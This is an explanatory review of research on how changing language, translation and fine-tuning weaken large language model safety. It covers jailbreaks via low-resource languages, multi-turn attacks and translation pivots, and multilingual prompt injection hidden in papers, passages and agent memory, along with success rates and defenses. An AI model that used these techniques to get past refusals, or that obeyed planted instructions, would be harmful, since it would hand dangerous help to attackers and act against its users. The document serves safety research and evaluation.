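# How changing language, translating and adapting a model weaken the safety of large language models

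## The threat model: who can exploit language, and with what access

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, programs in which a model reads files, searches the web and operates other software on a user's behalf. The companies that build the models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. They do most of that training in English, but people use the models in many other languages, and the models refuse such requests more reliably in some languages than in others.

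A model's safety can weaken in three ways. A person can put a harmful request in another language, or in several at once. A human or machine translator can come between the person and the model, or between the model and the software that checks its answers. Or someone can train a finished model further, which can weaken its refusals even in languages absent from the new examples. Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what access they have and what they want from it. Here, the threat model must also include people who intend no harm.

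### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection, drawn largely from the web. This gives the model its knowledge and its languages, but not a dependable habit of refusing harmful requests, which comes from a later and much smaller stage called safety training. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), developers typically have people or another AI model judge the model's answers, then train it further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the judges consistently prefer refusals to prompts that ask for help with fraud, the model starts to refuse such prompts. Developers can only cover a sample of harmful requests this way, and they rely on the model to generalize to the rest.

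Safety training is mostly in English. It rarely takes place in other languages, and then only in a handful with plentiful data, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 high-ranking models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only 5 had reports that described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Companies can do this work without reporting it, so the true number may be higher.

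Safety research also favors English. In the conferences and workshops that Yong and colleagues surveyed, English-only safety papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and about half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. In discussing testing, the Forum points to one cause: few people have both the fluency and the subject expertise needed to test the most dangerous subjects in each added language.

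### Mismatched generalisation

A language is high-resource if it makes up a large share of the text that models train on, and low-resource if it makes up a small share. Most of that text comes from the web, so a language's share of web text indicates fairly well which group it belongs to. The number of speakers is a poor guide. For example, Yong and colleagues class Swahili and Telugu as under-resourced, although tens of millions of people speak each.

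Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, use a finer scale of six classes, taken from Joshi and colleagues (2020). Languages in the top class have plenty of raw text, plenty of labelled examples and strong industrial support. Languages in the next class have abundant raw text but few labelled examples, so a model can become fluent in them from the raw text but have too few labelled examples to learn what to refuse. Languages in the bottom class have almost no digital presence. Of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 89.7% included at least one language from the top class and 7.7% included at least one from the bottom.

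Wei and colleagues gave this failure its usual name, mismatched generalisation. It occurs when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Their main example was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. The large models of the time had learned Base64 during pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but their safety training had probably never included harmful requests in that form, so they answered them. Wei and colleagues put translation into other languages in the same category. They distinguished mismatched generalisation from a second failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. Jailbreaks of this second kind (inputs that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse) work in plain English.

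Earlier work had claimed that safety training generalises across languages, and Wei and colleagues replied only that Base64 gave reason for caution about how far it does. Their stronger argument is that a bigger model with more pretraining understands more languages and encodings, so unless the developer extends safety training at the same pace, more of them are left uncovered. The models they attacked, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long obsolete, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this argument to explain why combinations of tricks might succeed where each alone fails.

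The idea also implies that missing safety training matters less in languages the model barely knows, because the model cannot give much help in them. The danger should be greatest in languages that the model handles well enough to be useful but that its safety training did not cover.

Not every measurement shows a gap between English and other languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) scored how far agents carried out illicit tasks over several turns of conversation. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% in English and between 67.1% and 73.4% in three other languages, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% in English and between 46.3% and 48.7% in the others. These agents already did a good deal of harm in English, so there were fewer refusals for a change of language to remove.

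### Three levels of access

Most people can only send prompts. Under Wei and colleagues' strict definition of this position, the attacker types into a chat window, cannot see the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the training data, and cannot alter the developer's standing instructions or the message history. The attacker can still try again and adjust to each reply. Switching languages is easy at this level, since translating a request takes no technical skill and translation software is available for free. The provider can still defend the model by closing accounts or running a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

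An attacker who can influence the training data has more access. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a set of examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. The company can screen the examples and test the finished copy. Someone who isn't a customer can also influence the training data, by slipping bad examples into a dataset that a developer later uses. The aim may be to remove refusals in general or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites work by Poppi and colleagues (2025) in which a small toxic dataset in one language was enough to break down safety in others. A company that screens uploads only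 in English would miss such a dataset if it were in another language.

Anyone who holds a model's weights has full control of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on any examples, edit its internals, and run it without a guard model or a company monitoring its use. An attacker with this access has little need for language tricks for private use, because removing the refusals directly is more thorough. Language matters at this level mainly because damage to safety in one language spreads to others, and because many people with this access are honest developers adapting a model for their own market.

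That last group needs a separate place in the threat model. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who taught a model a low-resource language with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The training examples contained nothing harmful, but the model still became worse at refusing harmful requests. A developer who does this has the same access as the most powerful attacker but no bad intent, and may release the model without knowing that its safety has weakened.

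Ordinary users can also trigger unsafe answers by accident. Dan and colleagues use Deng and colleagues' (2024) distinction between intentional jailbreaks, where someone combines another language with malicious instructions, and unintentional ones, where a user writes in an underrepresented language and gets an unsafe answer. An example of the second is a teenager who asks about self-harm in the language spoken at home and gets a harmful reply. Banning accounts deters attackers but doesn't protect this teenager, who needs the model to behave as well in that language as it does in English.

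### Four axes and five failure patterns

Dan and colleagues compare the routes along four axes: whether a text keeps to one language or mixes several; whether it uses the standard script or a mixed or transliterated one (transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one); whether it reaches the model directly or through translation; and whether its harm is recognised everywhere or depends on local norms. Yong and colleagues give an example of harm that depends on local norms. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent seen as having adopted Western values, and a filter that treats the word only as the name of a fruit will let the insult through.

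| Route | Axis it mainly tests | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language shift: the whole request in a language other than English | Mix of languages | Prompts |
| Translation pivot: a translation step before the model or its checks, sometimes with a translation back | Use of translation | Prompts |
| Code-switching: two or more languages in one text | Mix of languages, mix of scripts | Prompts |
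| Transliteration | Mix of scripts | Prompts |
| Fine-tuning, with harmful or harmless examples | Cultural norms, together with the other three | Training data, a fine-tuning service or the weights |

The scheme fits prompts better than training, because all four axes describe a piece of text, whereas fine-tuning changes the model that processes it. Dan and colleagues classify fine-tuning by how it can shift a model's behaviour across languages and local norms. Even for prompts, the first axis only runs from one language to several, so a request in English and the same request in Telugu fall at the same point, although a language-shift attack consists of changing only the language. A fifth axis for how well the training data cover the language would have been useful.

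The Forum's brief groups the failures into five patterns by what goes wrong in practice. First, a request refused in English succeeds in a lower-resource language. Second, a prompt that mixes languages, dialects or scripts gets past filters built on single-language text. Third, an alternate script or romanised spelling hides a request from pattern-matching filters, though the model can still read it. Fourth, an agent acts on instructions in another language hidden in a document, a web page or a tool's output. Fifth, a model misjudges what is harmful because local norms, laws or institutions differ from those its developers had in mind. The list omits fine-tuning. Of the five patterns, only hidden instructions fall outside the survey's axes.

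The Forum acknowledges that nobody has established whether the weaker performance outside English comes from the model, the filters around it, or both. Someone with prompt access to a commercial product faces both the model and its filters, while someone with the weights faces only the model.

### Counting successes

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as counted by a stated judge. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests in English and the judge marks 4 as answered, a rate of 4%. The tester then translates the requests, and the judge marks 30 as answered, 50 as refused and 20 as incoherent. The rate is now 30%, or 37.5% if the tester leaves out the incoherent replies. Wei and colleagues kept a separate label for unclear outcomes for this reason. They did not grade answers for accuracy, so an attack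 could count as a success even if the advice it produced was wrong.

The judge is often another language model, and its reliability can also vary with the language. Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes a trial of agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. One model judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%.

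### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can exploit an agent that reads material its user did not write. In an indirect prompt injection, as *MIPIAD* (2026) describes it, the attacker hides malicious instructions in retrieved documents, emails, tables, web pages or code. The attacker needs no account and no access to the model's weights, only a way to put text where the agent will find it. An attack succeeds when the model follows the planted instruction, so success rates are not comparable with those for direct requests. *MIPIAD* calls the multilingual case underexplored, and the existing experiments differ in which part of the input they translate.

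Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, translated the instruction itself. They took 484 accepted machine-learning papers, hid a line in white text on the first page telling the reviewer to reject the paper, and had one open model, Llama 3, review each version. When the line was in English, it made the decision harsher for 99.2% of papers. It did so for 99.0% and 88.0% in two other languages, but for only 19.8% in a third. In that third language, 37.0% of decisions changed at all, about as many for the better as for the worse, which looks more like noise than an effect of the instruction. They suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in that language. However, they used machine translation and do not report whether each script was extracted intact from the PDF, so a garbled line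 could partly explain the result.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in passages, using English and seven other languages, and had two open models judge whether the passages answered a search query. GPT-OSS-20B overrated 69% of passages when the instruction was in English and 18% to 38% when it was in another language. Qwen3-32B overrated 54% with English instructions and 31% to 62% with the others. The paper gives two counts for untouched passages, on which GPT-OSS-20B overrated 22% or 19% and Qwen3-32B 26% or 23%, so the weakest injections had no measurable effect.

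English was therefore the strongest choice, or close to it, in both experiments. This makes sense because a planted instruction works only if the model understands and obeys it, whereas a harmful request is more likely to succeed in a language that safety training fails to reach. Another language would help the attacker chiefly by getting the planted instruction past a filter, which is what the Forum fears. Vo and colleagues tried one filter, a language model that looks for injected text and removes it. It cut the planted instructions' success rate to 19–25% for one judge and 28–30% for the other, whatever the language. A list of forbidden English phrases would do worse, though they did not measure one.

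*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks meant to plant an entry in an agent's long-term memory. It kept the attack in English and translated the document around it into 20 other languages, with 10 samples in each. Across six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of the attack succeeded in 0% to 77.0% of attempts, depending on the model, and a more elaborate version in 66.0% to 99.5%. Evidently, a document in another language does not protect an agent from an English instruction inside it. A carefully optimised defensive prompt cut the elaborate attack's success rate to 7.5% or less on every model, but a variant of that attack still succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on one model.

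The clearest sign that language makes agents less safe comes from translating the user's tasks. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, ran 400 security tasks on an agent built on GPT-5-mini, leaving the tools and documents in English. Attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time when the task was in English and 47.3% of the time on average across eleven other languages. Translating the tasks back into English first lowered the average only to 40.4%. However, *MAPS* is unclear about an important detail, whether the adversarial prompts were translated. One passage states that they stayed exactly as they were, and another that direct translations of them were enough to cause the failures.

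Seah and colleagues translated the tasks and, where realistic, the tools. The tests included injected instructions, openly harmful requests, and harmless tasks that an agent could handle carelessly. The larger of their two agents behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in 14% to 35%. The larger agent was slightly safer in English, but the smaller was not, and they found no consistent pattern by language. With 156 tasks per language and a single run, they could have missed a modest pattern. Their pass rate is also an imperfect measure of safety, since an agent failed if it refused the user's harmless task but could pass if it copied out a planted instruction as plain text without treating it as an order.

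## Asking in a language other than English

The simplest route is the language shift, where the whole request is in a language other than English. Researchers began to measure its effect in the autumn of 2023, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and the more capable GPT-4.

### The first measurements

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with a small pilot. They used Google Translate to put 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages, then sent them to GPT-3.5. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. High-resource languages each made up more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The average share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in the high-resource group to about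 55% in the low-resource group. These rates are high partly because the 15 prompts were written to get past a model's safety training.

For the main experiment, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from a red-teaming collection by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, three from each group. Later experimenters have reused the resulting dataset, MultiJail. Deng's team machine-translated each answer into English, and GPT-4 graded it as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). In the pilot, GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

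The models received each translated request in two scenarios. In the unintentional scenario, they received the request alone. In the intentional scenario, the request followed an English jailbreak instruction copied from a public website. The table gives the share of all answers that were unsafe.

| Language of the request | GPT-3.5, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | GPT-3.5, with jailbreak instruction | GPT-4, with jailbreak instruction |
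|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| High-resource (three languages) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 81.9% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource (three) | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81.5% | 37.1% |
| Low-resource (three) | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79.4% | 44.8% |
| Average of the nine | 10.2% | 6.0% | 80.9% | 40.7% |

When given only the request, both models produced unsafe answers several times as often in other languages as in English, though most of their answers were still safe. GPT-3.5's average for low-resource languages is raised by one language, in which 28.3% of answers were unsafe. The other two average 8.3%, which is lower than the average for medium-resource languages. The link between low-resource languages and unsafe answers is more consistent for GPT-4, since each of the three low-resource languages had a higher rate of unsafe answers than any of the other six.

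These averages describe the risk to a user who speaks one language. An attacker can try several, so Deng and colleagues also counted the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine translations. This happened with 44.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 27.3% of requests to GPT-4. The attacker also doesn't need to speak any of the languages. When the researchers replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's average rate of unsafe answers went from 10.2% to 11.2%.

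In the intentional scenario, the jailbreak instruction had a larger effect than the language of the request. It raised GPT-3.5's rate from 0.6% to 72.1% in English, and changing the language of the request added another 9 points on average (12 for GPT-4). The differences between the resource groups also mostly disappeared. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak instruction too, GPT-3.5's average fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They attribute the drop to the model understanding the instruction less well.

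Results for two of the open models tested help to show where the gap comes from. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of the English requests but only 37.3% of the others, because nearly a third of its answers outside English were invalid. It refused few requests even in English, so changing the language mainly made its answers less coherent. SeaLLM-v2, trained on Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers 2.9% to 6.0% of the time in the three MultiJail languages it covered and 4.8% to 30.5% of the time in the other six.

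MultiJail consists almost entirely of openly harmful requests. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called XSafety, with 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages. The items are divided equally among 14 kinds of problem, including insults, privacy, mental health and attempts to override a model's instructions. The researchers took most items from a Chinese benchmark, leaving out anything tied to China. Professional translators corrected Google's translations in two rounds, changing 15.5% of them in the first and 3.4% in the second.

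All four models tested were less safe in every other language they supported than in English. The unsafe rate rose from 1.0% in English to an average of 15.9% in other languages for GPT-3.5, from 10.3% to 18.7% for Google's PaLM-2, from 14.6% to 23.6% for Meta's Llama 2, and from 6.0% to 33.4% for Vicuna. GPT-3.5 was less safe even in languages that are common on the web, with unsafe rates of 13.7% in French and 14.7% in German. Each of those languages made up less than 2% of the training text of GPT-3, its predecessor, so GPT-3.5 may have been less familiar with them than their presence on the web suggests.

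Part of the gap XSafety found between English and other languages has little to do with refusing. One of its 14 categories tests common sense about physical danger with multiple-choice questions, such as which of two ways of keeping warm is unsafe. A model that picks the wrong option has misunderstood the question or lacks the knowledge, and Wang and colleagues found this category the hardest across languages. The grading is also a weakness, because GPT-3.5 judged the answers, including its own. Human annotators later rechecked 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in five categories, leaving out common sense. For GPT-3.5, they found a smaller but still large gap, with 2.3% of English answers unsafe and an average of 8.5% in seven other languages, compared with 2.0% and 10.4% under the automatic judge.

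Wang and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3.5 to think in English before answering in the user's language. Across three of the harder categories and four languages, this lowered the average unsafe rate from 16.8% to 9.7%. The relative reduction ranged from 14% to 78% across the languages. Evidently, at least some of the model's English safety training could apply to these requests, but asking in another language didn't reliably activate it.

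### Harmful answers and irrelevant ones

A model can fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses, or because it hasn't understood the request. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two separately. They machine-translated a published set of harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, translated GPT-4's answers back into English, and had GPT-4 label each answer as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. From the labels they calculated two rates:

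- harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)
- following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

In the high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 25% to 38% and the following rate was 65% to 82%. The low-resource averages are 30% and 74%, although the paper's introduction gives 35% and 80%.

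The harmful rate leaves irrelevant answers out of the denominator, so it overstates how often a request gets a harmful answer. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22 harmful answers, 52 refusals and 26 irrelevant answers per 100 requests in a low-resource language. The 22% harmful share is still about twice the 10.2% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in low-resource languages, but the two studies used different requests, languages and translation methods. Yong, Menghini and Bach also reported in 2023 that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages made GPT-4 far more likely to answer them.

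Shen and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 2 before and after safety training. The version without safety training had a harmful rate of 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones, a gap of 3 points. In Meta's safety-trained chat version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, a gap of 21 points. Safety training therefore widened the gap by working much better in high-resource languages, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

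However, the chat version gave a relevant answer 90.8% of the time in high-resource languages and only 36.8% of the time in low-resource ones. The same multiplication gives roughly 32 harmful answers per 100 requests in a high-resource language and 21 in a low-resource one. So in low-resource languages the model refused a smaller share of the requests it understood, but an attacker would get fewer harmful answers overall.

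Adding these languages to safety training does not fully fix the problem. Shen and colleagues translated a set of safety examples into both groups of languages and trained Llama 2 on all of them together. When they trained the model to imitate good answers, the harmful rate fell by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and the first learns to get higher scores, and the rates ended only 11.4 and 2.4 points below their original levels. The scoring model was part of the problem. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

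They conclude that the problem comes from pretraining, because a model trained on very little text in a language can't learn what to refuse from examples in that language. This is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. They repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 that had been pretrained on more multilingual text, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between them didn't change. Bad machine translation of the safety examples could also explain why the model learned so little from them. The small version of Llama 2 they used was also far weaker in these languages than GPT-4.

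### Single messages to later models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used four African languages (Afrikaans, Kiswahili/Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu), each of which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl.

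To keep bad translations from affecting the results, the researchers used Google Translate to translate the MultiJail requests into each language and back into English, then compared the back-translations with the originals using three similarity measures. They kept the 47 requests that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on all three. They labelled the answers by hand as harmful, safe, or unrelated and invalid.

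Single translated messages mostly failed to get harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Those percentages are consistent with 8 and 6 harmful answers out of 46, so DeepSeek differs from the other models by only a few answers. Pooling the models, Marx and Dunaiski found that language affected whether an answer was harmful, safe or unrelated, but they found no significant effect on harmfulness when safe and unrelated answers were grouped together (p = 0.089). They infer that translation alone no longer gets past these models' safety training.

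That holds for large effects, but with 47 requests, one answer changes a rate by about 2 percentage points, so an effect of the size that Deng and colleagues measured on GPT-4 would be easy to miss. English had the lowest harmful rate on every model, so there may still be a small effect. The strict filter may also have favoured short, plain requests, since these are easiest to translate accurately, and models may recognise them as harmful more easily.

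Marx and Dunaiski see a steep improvement since 2023, when, they write, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.49% of the MultiJail requests in Kiswahili. That figure is correct, but it comes from the intentional scenario, where the English jailbreak instruction preceded each request. Without the instruction, Deng and colleagues recorded 7.94%. The newer models were also tested without it, so 7.94% is the right figure to compare them with. DeepSeek's 13.0% is higher, and the other models, all at 10% or below, had little room to improve on 7.94%.

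Models may well have become safer in the languages where the early rates of harmful answers were much higher. Nearly all of the newer rates are below the 22 harmful answers per 100 requests calculated from Shen and colleagues' figures for GPT-4. But the languages and requests overlap too little to show how much has changed.

### Conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful purpose over several messages, each of which looks harmless or nearly so. Marx and Dunaiski tested this with a public collection of 537 conversations in which human red-teamers had jailbroken a model. Of these, 55 passed their translation filter. A program sent the messages to each of the seven models one at a time, in English and in the four other languages, without adapting them to the model's replies. In a further test on three of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok), native speakers corrected the first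 message, then continued the conversation in their own words for up to ten messages.

| Language | Harmful outcome, scripted conversations (seven models) | Harmful outcome, human testers (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Attacking a model with a translated conversation changes both the language and the number of messages. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, conversations, rather than translation, got past the models' refusals. The harmful rate in isiXhosa rose from under 10% with single messages to 45.7% with conversations, but it also went from very low to very high in English, so the increase did not depend on using a low-resource language. Among the conversations, switching from English to another language lowered the average rate by between 3 and 27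 points.

The single messages and the conversations came from different collections with different requests, so the rise can't be attributed to the number of messages alone. The conversations also favour English, because every one had succeeded in English before it was translated, which excluded any approach that fails in English but works in isiZulu.

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation, not to stronger refusals. They have good evidence that the models produced more gibberish and more irrelevant answers in these two languages. Their other evidence, from human testers, is weaker. The testers raised the rate by 12.3 points in isiXhosa and 12.7 in isiZulu, but they also raised it by 15.3 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. A person who reads the replies and adapts will do better than a fixed script in any language.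 The testers also had easier targets, since their three models did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the scripted test.

Testers also varied widely in skill. In isiZulu, the least successful got a harmful outcome in 29.2% of conversations and the most successful in 78.8%. Testers judged the success of their own conversations, and Kiswahili had only one tester. The Afrikaans result is probably the most informative, because Google's translations were best in that language and its three testers all scored between 86.7% and 91.0%. Their average was almost the same as in English, so a skilled person could get harmful outcomes from these models in either language, and a low-resource language gave no clear advantage.

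Developers have since released successors to all seven models. The agent experiments described earlier used some later systems and gave conflicting results on whether a gap between languages remains.

### How the risk grows with each message

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for English. Its method, MM-ART, replaces the human tester with a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. This attacking model works only in English, so software translates its messages into the chosen language and translates the replies back. Each conversation lasts five exchanges. The Amazon team used nearly 1,500 opening messages, most generated by other models and the rest written by people or taken from MultiJail. They tested six open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere in seven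 languages, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

The attack succeeded within five exchanges in 40.9% of the English conversations, averaged over the six models. The average was 48.7% in Spanish, French and German, and the rates ran from 59.0% to 71.1% in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The European languages made no consistent difference to the two largest Llama and Mistral models, each of which was slightly safer in one or two of those languages than in English. The Llama models did not officially support Arabic or Japanese but could converse in both, so a developer who tests only the supported languages would not notice how they behave in those two.

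The method also shows how the rate rises over a conversation. Excluding the two smallest models, it rose from 21% after the first exchange to 36% after the fifth in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. Singhania and colleagues describe the effects of language and length as additive, but in their figures the combined effect is slightly larger than the sum. Length alone added 15 points in English and language alone added 13 on the first exchange, so simple addition would put Japanese at 49% by the fifth. Multiplying the two proportional increases gives 58%, closer to the observed 62%. English, Spanish, French and German all started at about the same rate and diverged only from the second exchange on, so a test with single messages would have found no gap between them.

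These rates could only go up, because a conversation counted as a success at a given point if the model had already given an unsafe answer at or before it. Some of the rise comes from giving an attacker five tries instead of one. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, found four to five times fewer violations in the same conversations, although it too found more of them in the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Singhania and colleagues checked some of the disagreements by hand and concluded that Llama Guard was missing real violations.

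Differences in design could explain why English was safest here and least safe in the scripted conversations of Marx and Dunaiski. MM-ART adapts to each reply, so it can recover when a translated message goes wrong, and it doesn't start from conversations that had already worked in English. Translation software and the models themselves also handle its languages much better than isiXhosa and isiZulu, and mismatched generalisation should do the most damage in languages that a model handles well.

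The model's first reply seems to matter more than anything that follows. Across all languages and models, the first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and the attack succeeded by the fifth exchange in only 6.6% of those. In the rest it succeeded about 74% of the time, a figure calculated from the overall average of 54.7%. Singhania and colleagues suggest that an early refusal stays in the conversation and keeps the model cautious. The refused openings were probably also more blatant, on subjects where the model would have kept refusing anyway. Their attacking model could not start over after a refusal, whereas a person can open a new chat.

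## Translation between the user, the model and its safety checks

In MM-ART, software translated both sides of the conversation, and any attacker can do the same with a public translation service. Defenders also use such translation steps, called pivots, usually to bring text into English, where filters and refusals work best. Every pivot loses or changes some meaning, which can hinder the attacker, the filter or the ordinary user, depending on where the translation happens.

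### Translation around the model

An attacker using a pivot translates a request before sending it to the model, then translates the answer back. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests from the public AdvBench collection into twelve languages, four each of low-, medium- and high-resource. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and graded them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the harmful request, as a rejection if GPT-4 refused, and as unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

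In English, GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests, or 5 of the 520. In the four low-resource languages, the success rates were 53.08%, 43.08%, 28.85% and 15.96%. Like Deng and colleagues, the researchers calculated the share of requests that succeeded in at least one language of each group. The table compares these combined rates with those expected if success in each language were independent of success in the others.

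| Group of four languages | Best single language | Combined rate, if independent | Combined rate, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

To get the expected rate for the low-resource group, multiply the shares of requests that failed in each language and subtract the result from 1:

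1 − (0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404) ≈ 0.84

The observed combined rate of 79% is 5 points lower than it would be if success in each language were independent, so the successes overlapped a little, with some requests tending to work in several languages and others in none. If the same requests had worked every time, the combined rate would have been only 53%. A request that failed in one language often succeeded in another, which suggests that a lot depended on how each request came out in each translation.

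Yong, Menghini and Bach describe the 79% success rate as on par with or better than the best jailbreaks of the time, but it allows four attempts per request, while the jailbreaks had one. The most successful English jailbreak prompt they tried worked on 55.77% of the requests, slightly more than the best single language.

In two of the low-resource languages, 12% and 30% of the answers were unclear, and in the other two about 66% were. Some were repetitive or meaningless. In others, GPT-4 explained a sensitive term without giving any usable instructions, or misread the request, for instance by taking a "script" for hacking to be a script for the stage. Sometimes it only identified the language and translated the request into English. The researchers did not establish how much of the problem came from Google's translations and how much from GPT-4's limited ability in the languages.

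Because some answers were unclear, a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused. In the language where the attack succeeded 28.85% of the time, GPT-4 refused only 4.62% of the requests, the lowest share in any language tested. Most failures there happened because the request or the answer was garbled, so better translation could have made the attack more successful. The answers also lost some meaning, and the harmful ones were less detailed than those from the English jailbreak prompt. An answer only had to be on topic to count as a success.

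The average success rate across the four low-resource languages was 35%, higher than Deng and colleagues or Shen and colleagues found for GPT-4 with other requests and languages. This experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. All of these figures are now out of date, since Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated requests mostly fail against later models.

### Translating into English for the safety check

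A company that has a good English filter but no good filter for other languages can translate each message into English and check the translation. If only the filter receives the translation, the model still answers the original message, so an honest user is unaffected unless the filter makes a mistake. But the filter can't catch harmful content that is lost in translation, and the model still receives that content in the original. If the model receives the translation too, it gets the same text as the filter, but any translation error can also affect the answer.

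The most thorough measurements of such filters concern toxic language, such as insults and hate speech, rather than requests for dangerous help. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers from Meta and two universities tested 27 combinations of translators and detectors on human-written texts in 17 languages. They scored most of the combinations by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

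Translating text into English before checking it usually improved detection. The best combination of a translator and an English detector beat the best off-the-shelf detector working on the original text in 13 of 16 languages. For seven languages, the researchers also had a detector trained on the same kind of text as the test, and translation beat it in three. These comparisons somewhat favor translation, because its best result was chosen from more combinations. When the researchers used the same multilingual detector on both the translations and the originals, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

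The advantage was larger in languages with more web text and better translation. Translation therefore helps such a filter least in the languages where models' own refusals have tended to be weakest. The researchers warn that this approach could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages, even if it improves detection overall.

When used as a judge, however, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on English translations than on the originals in six of seven low-resource languages, although it had produced the translations itself. A small English detector was even more accurate on the same translations, also in six of the seven languages. Translation may therefore be worthwhile even for a low-resource language if the only other option is a general model that handles the language poorly.

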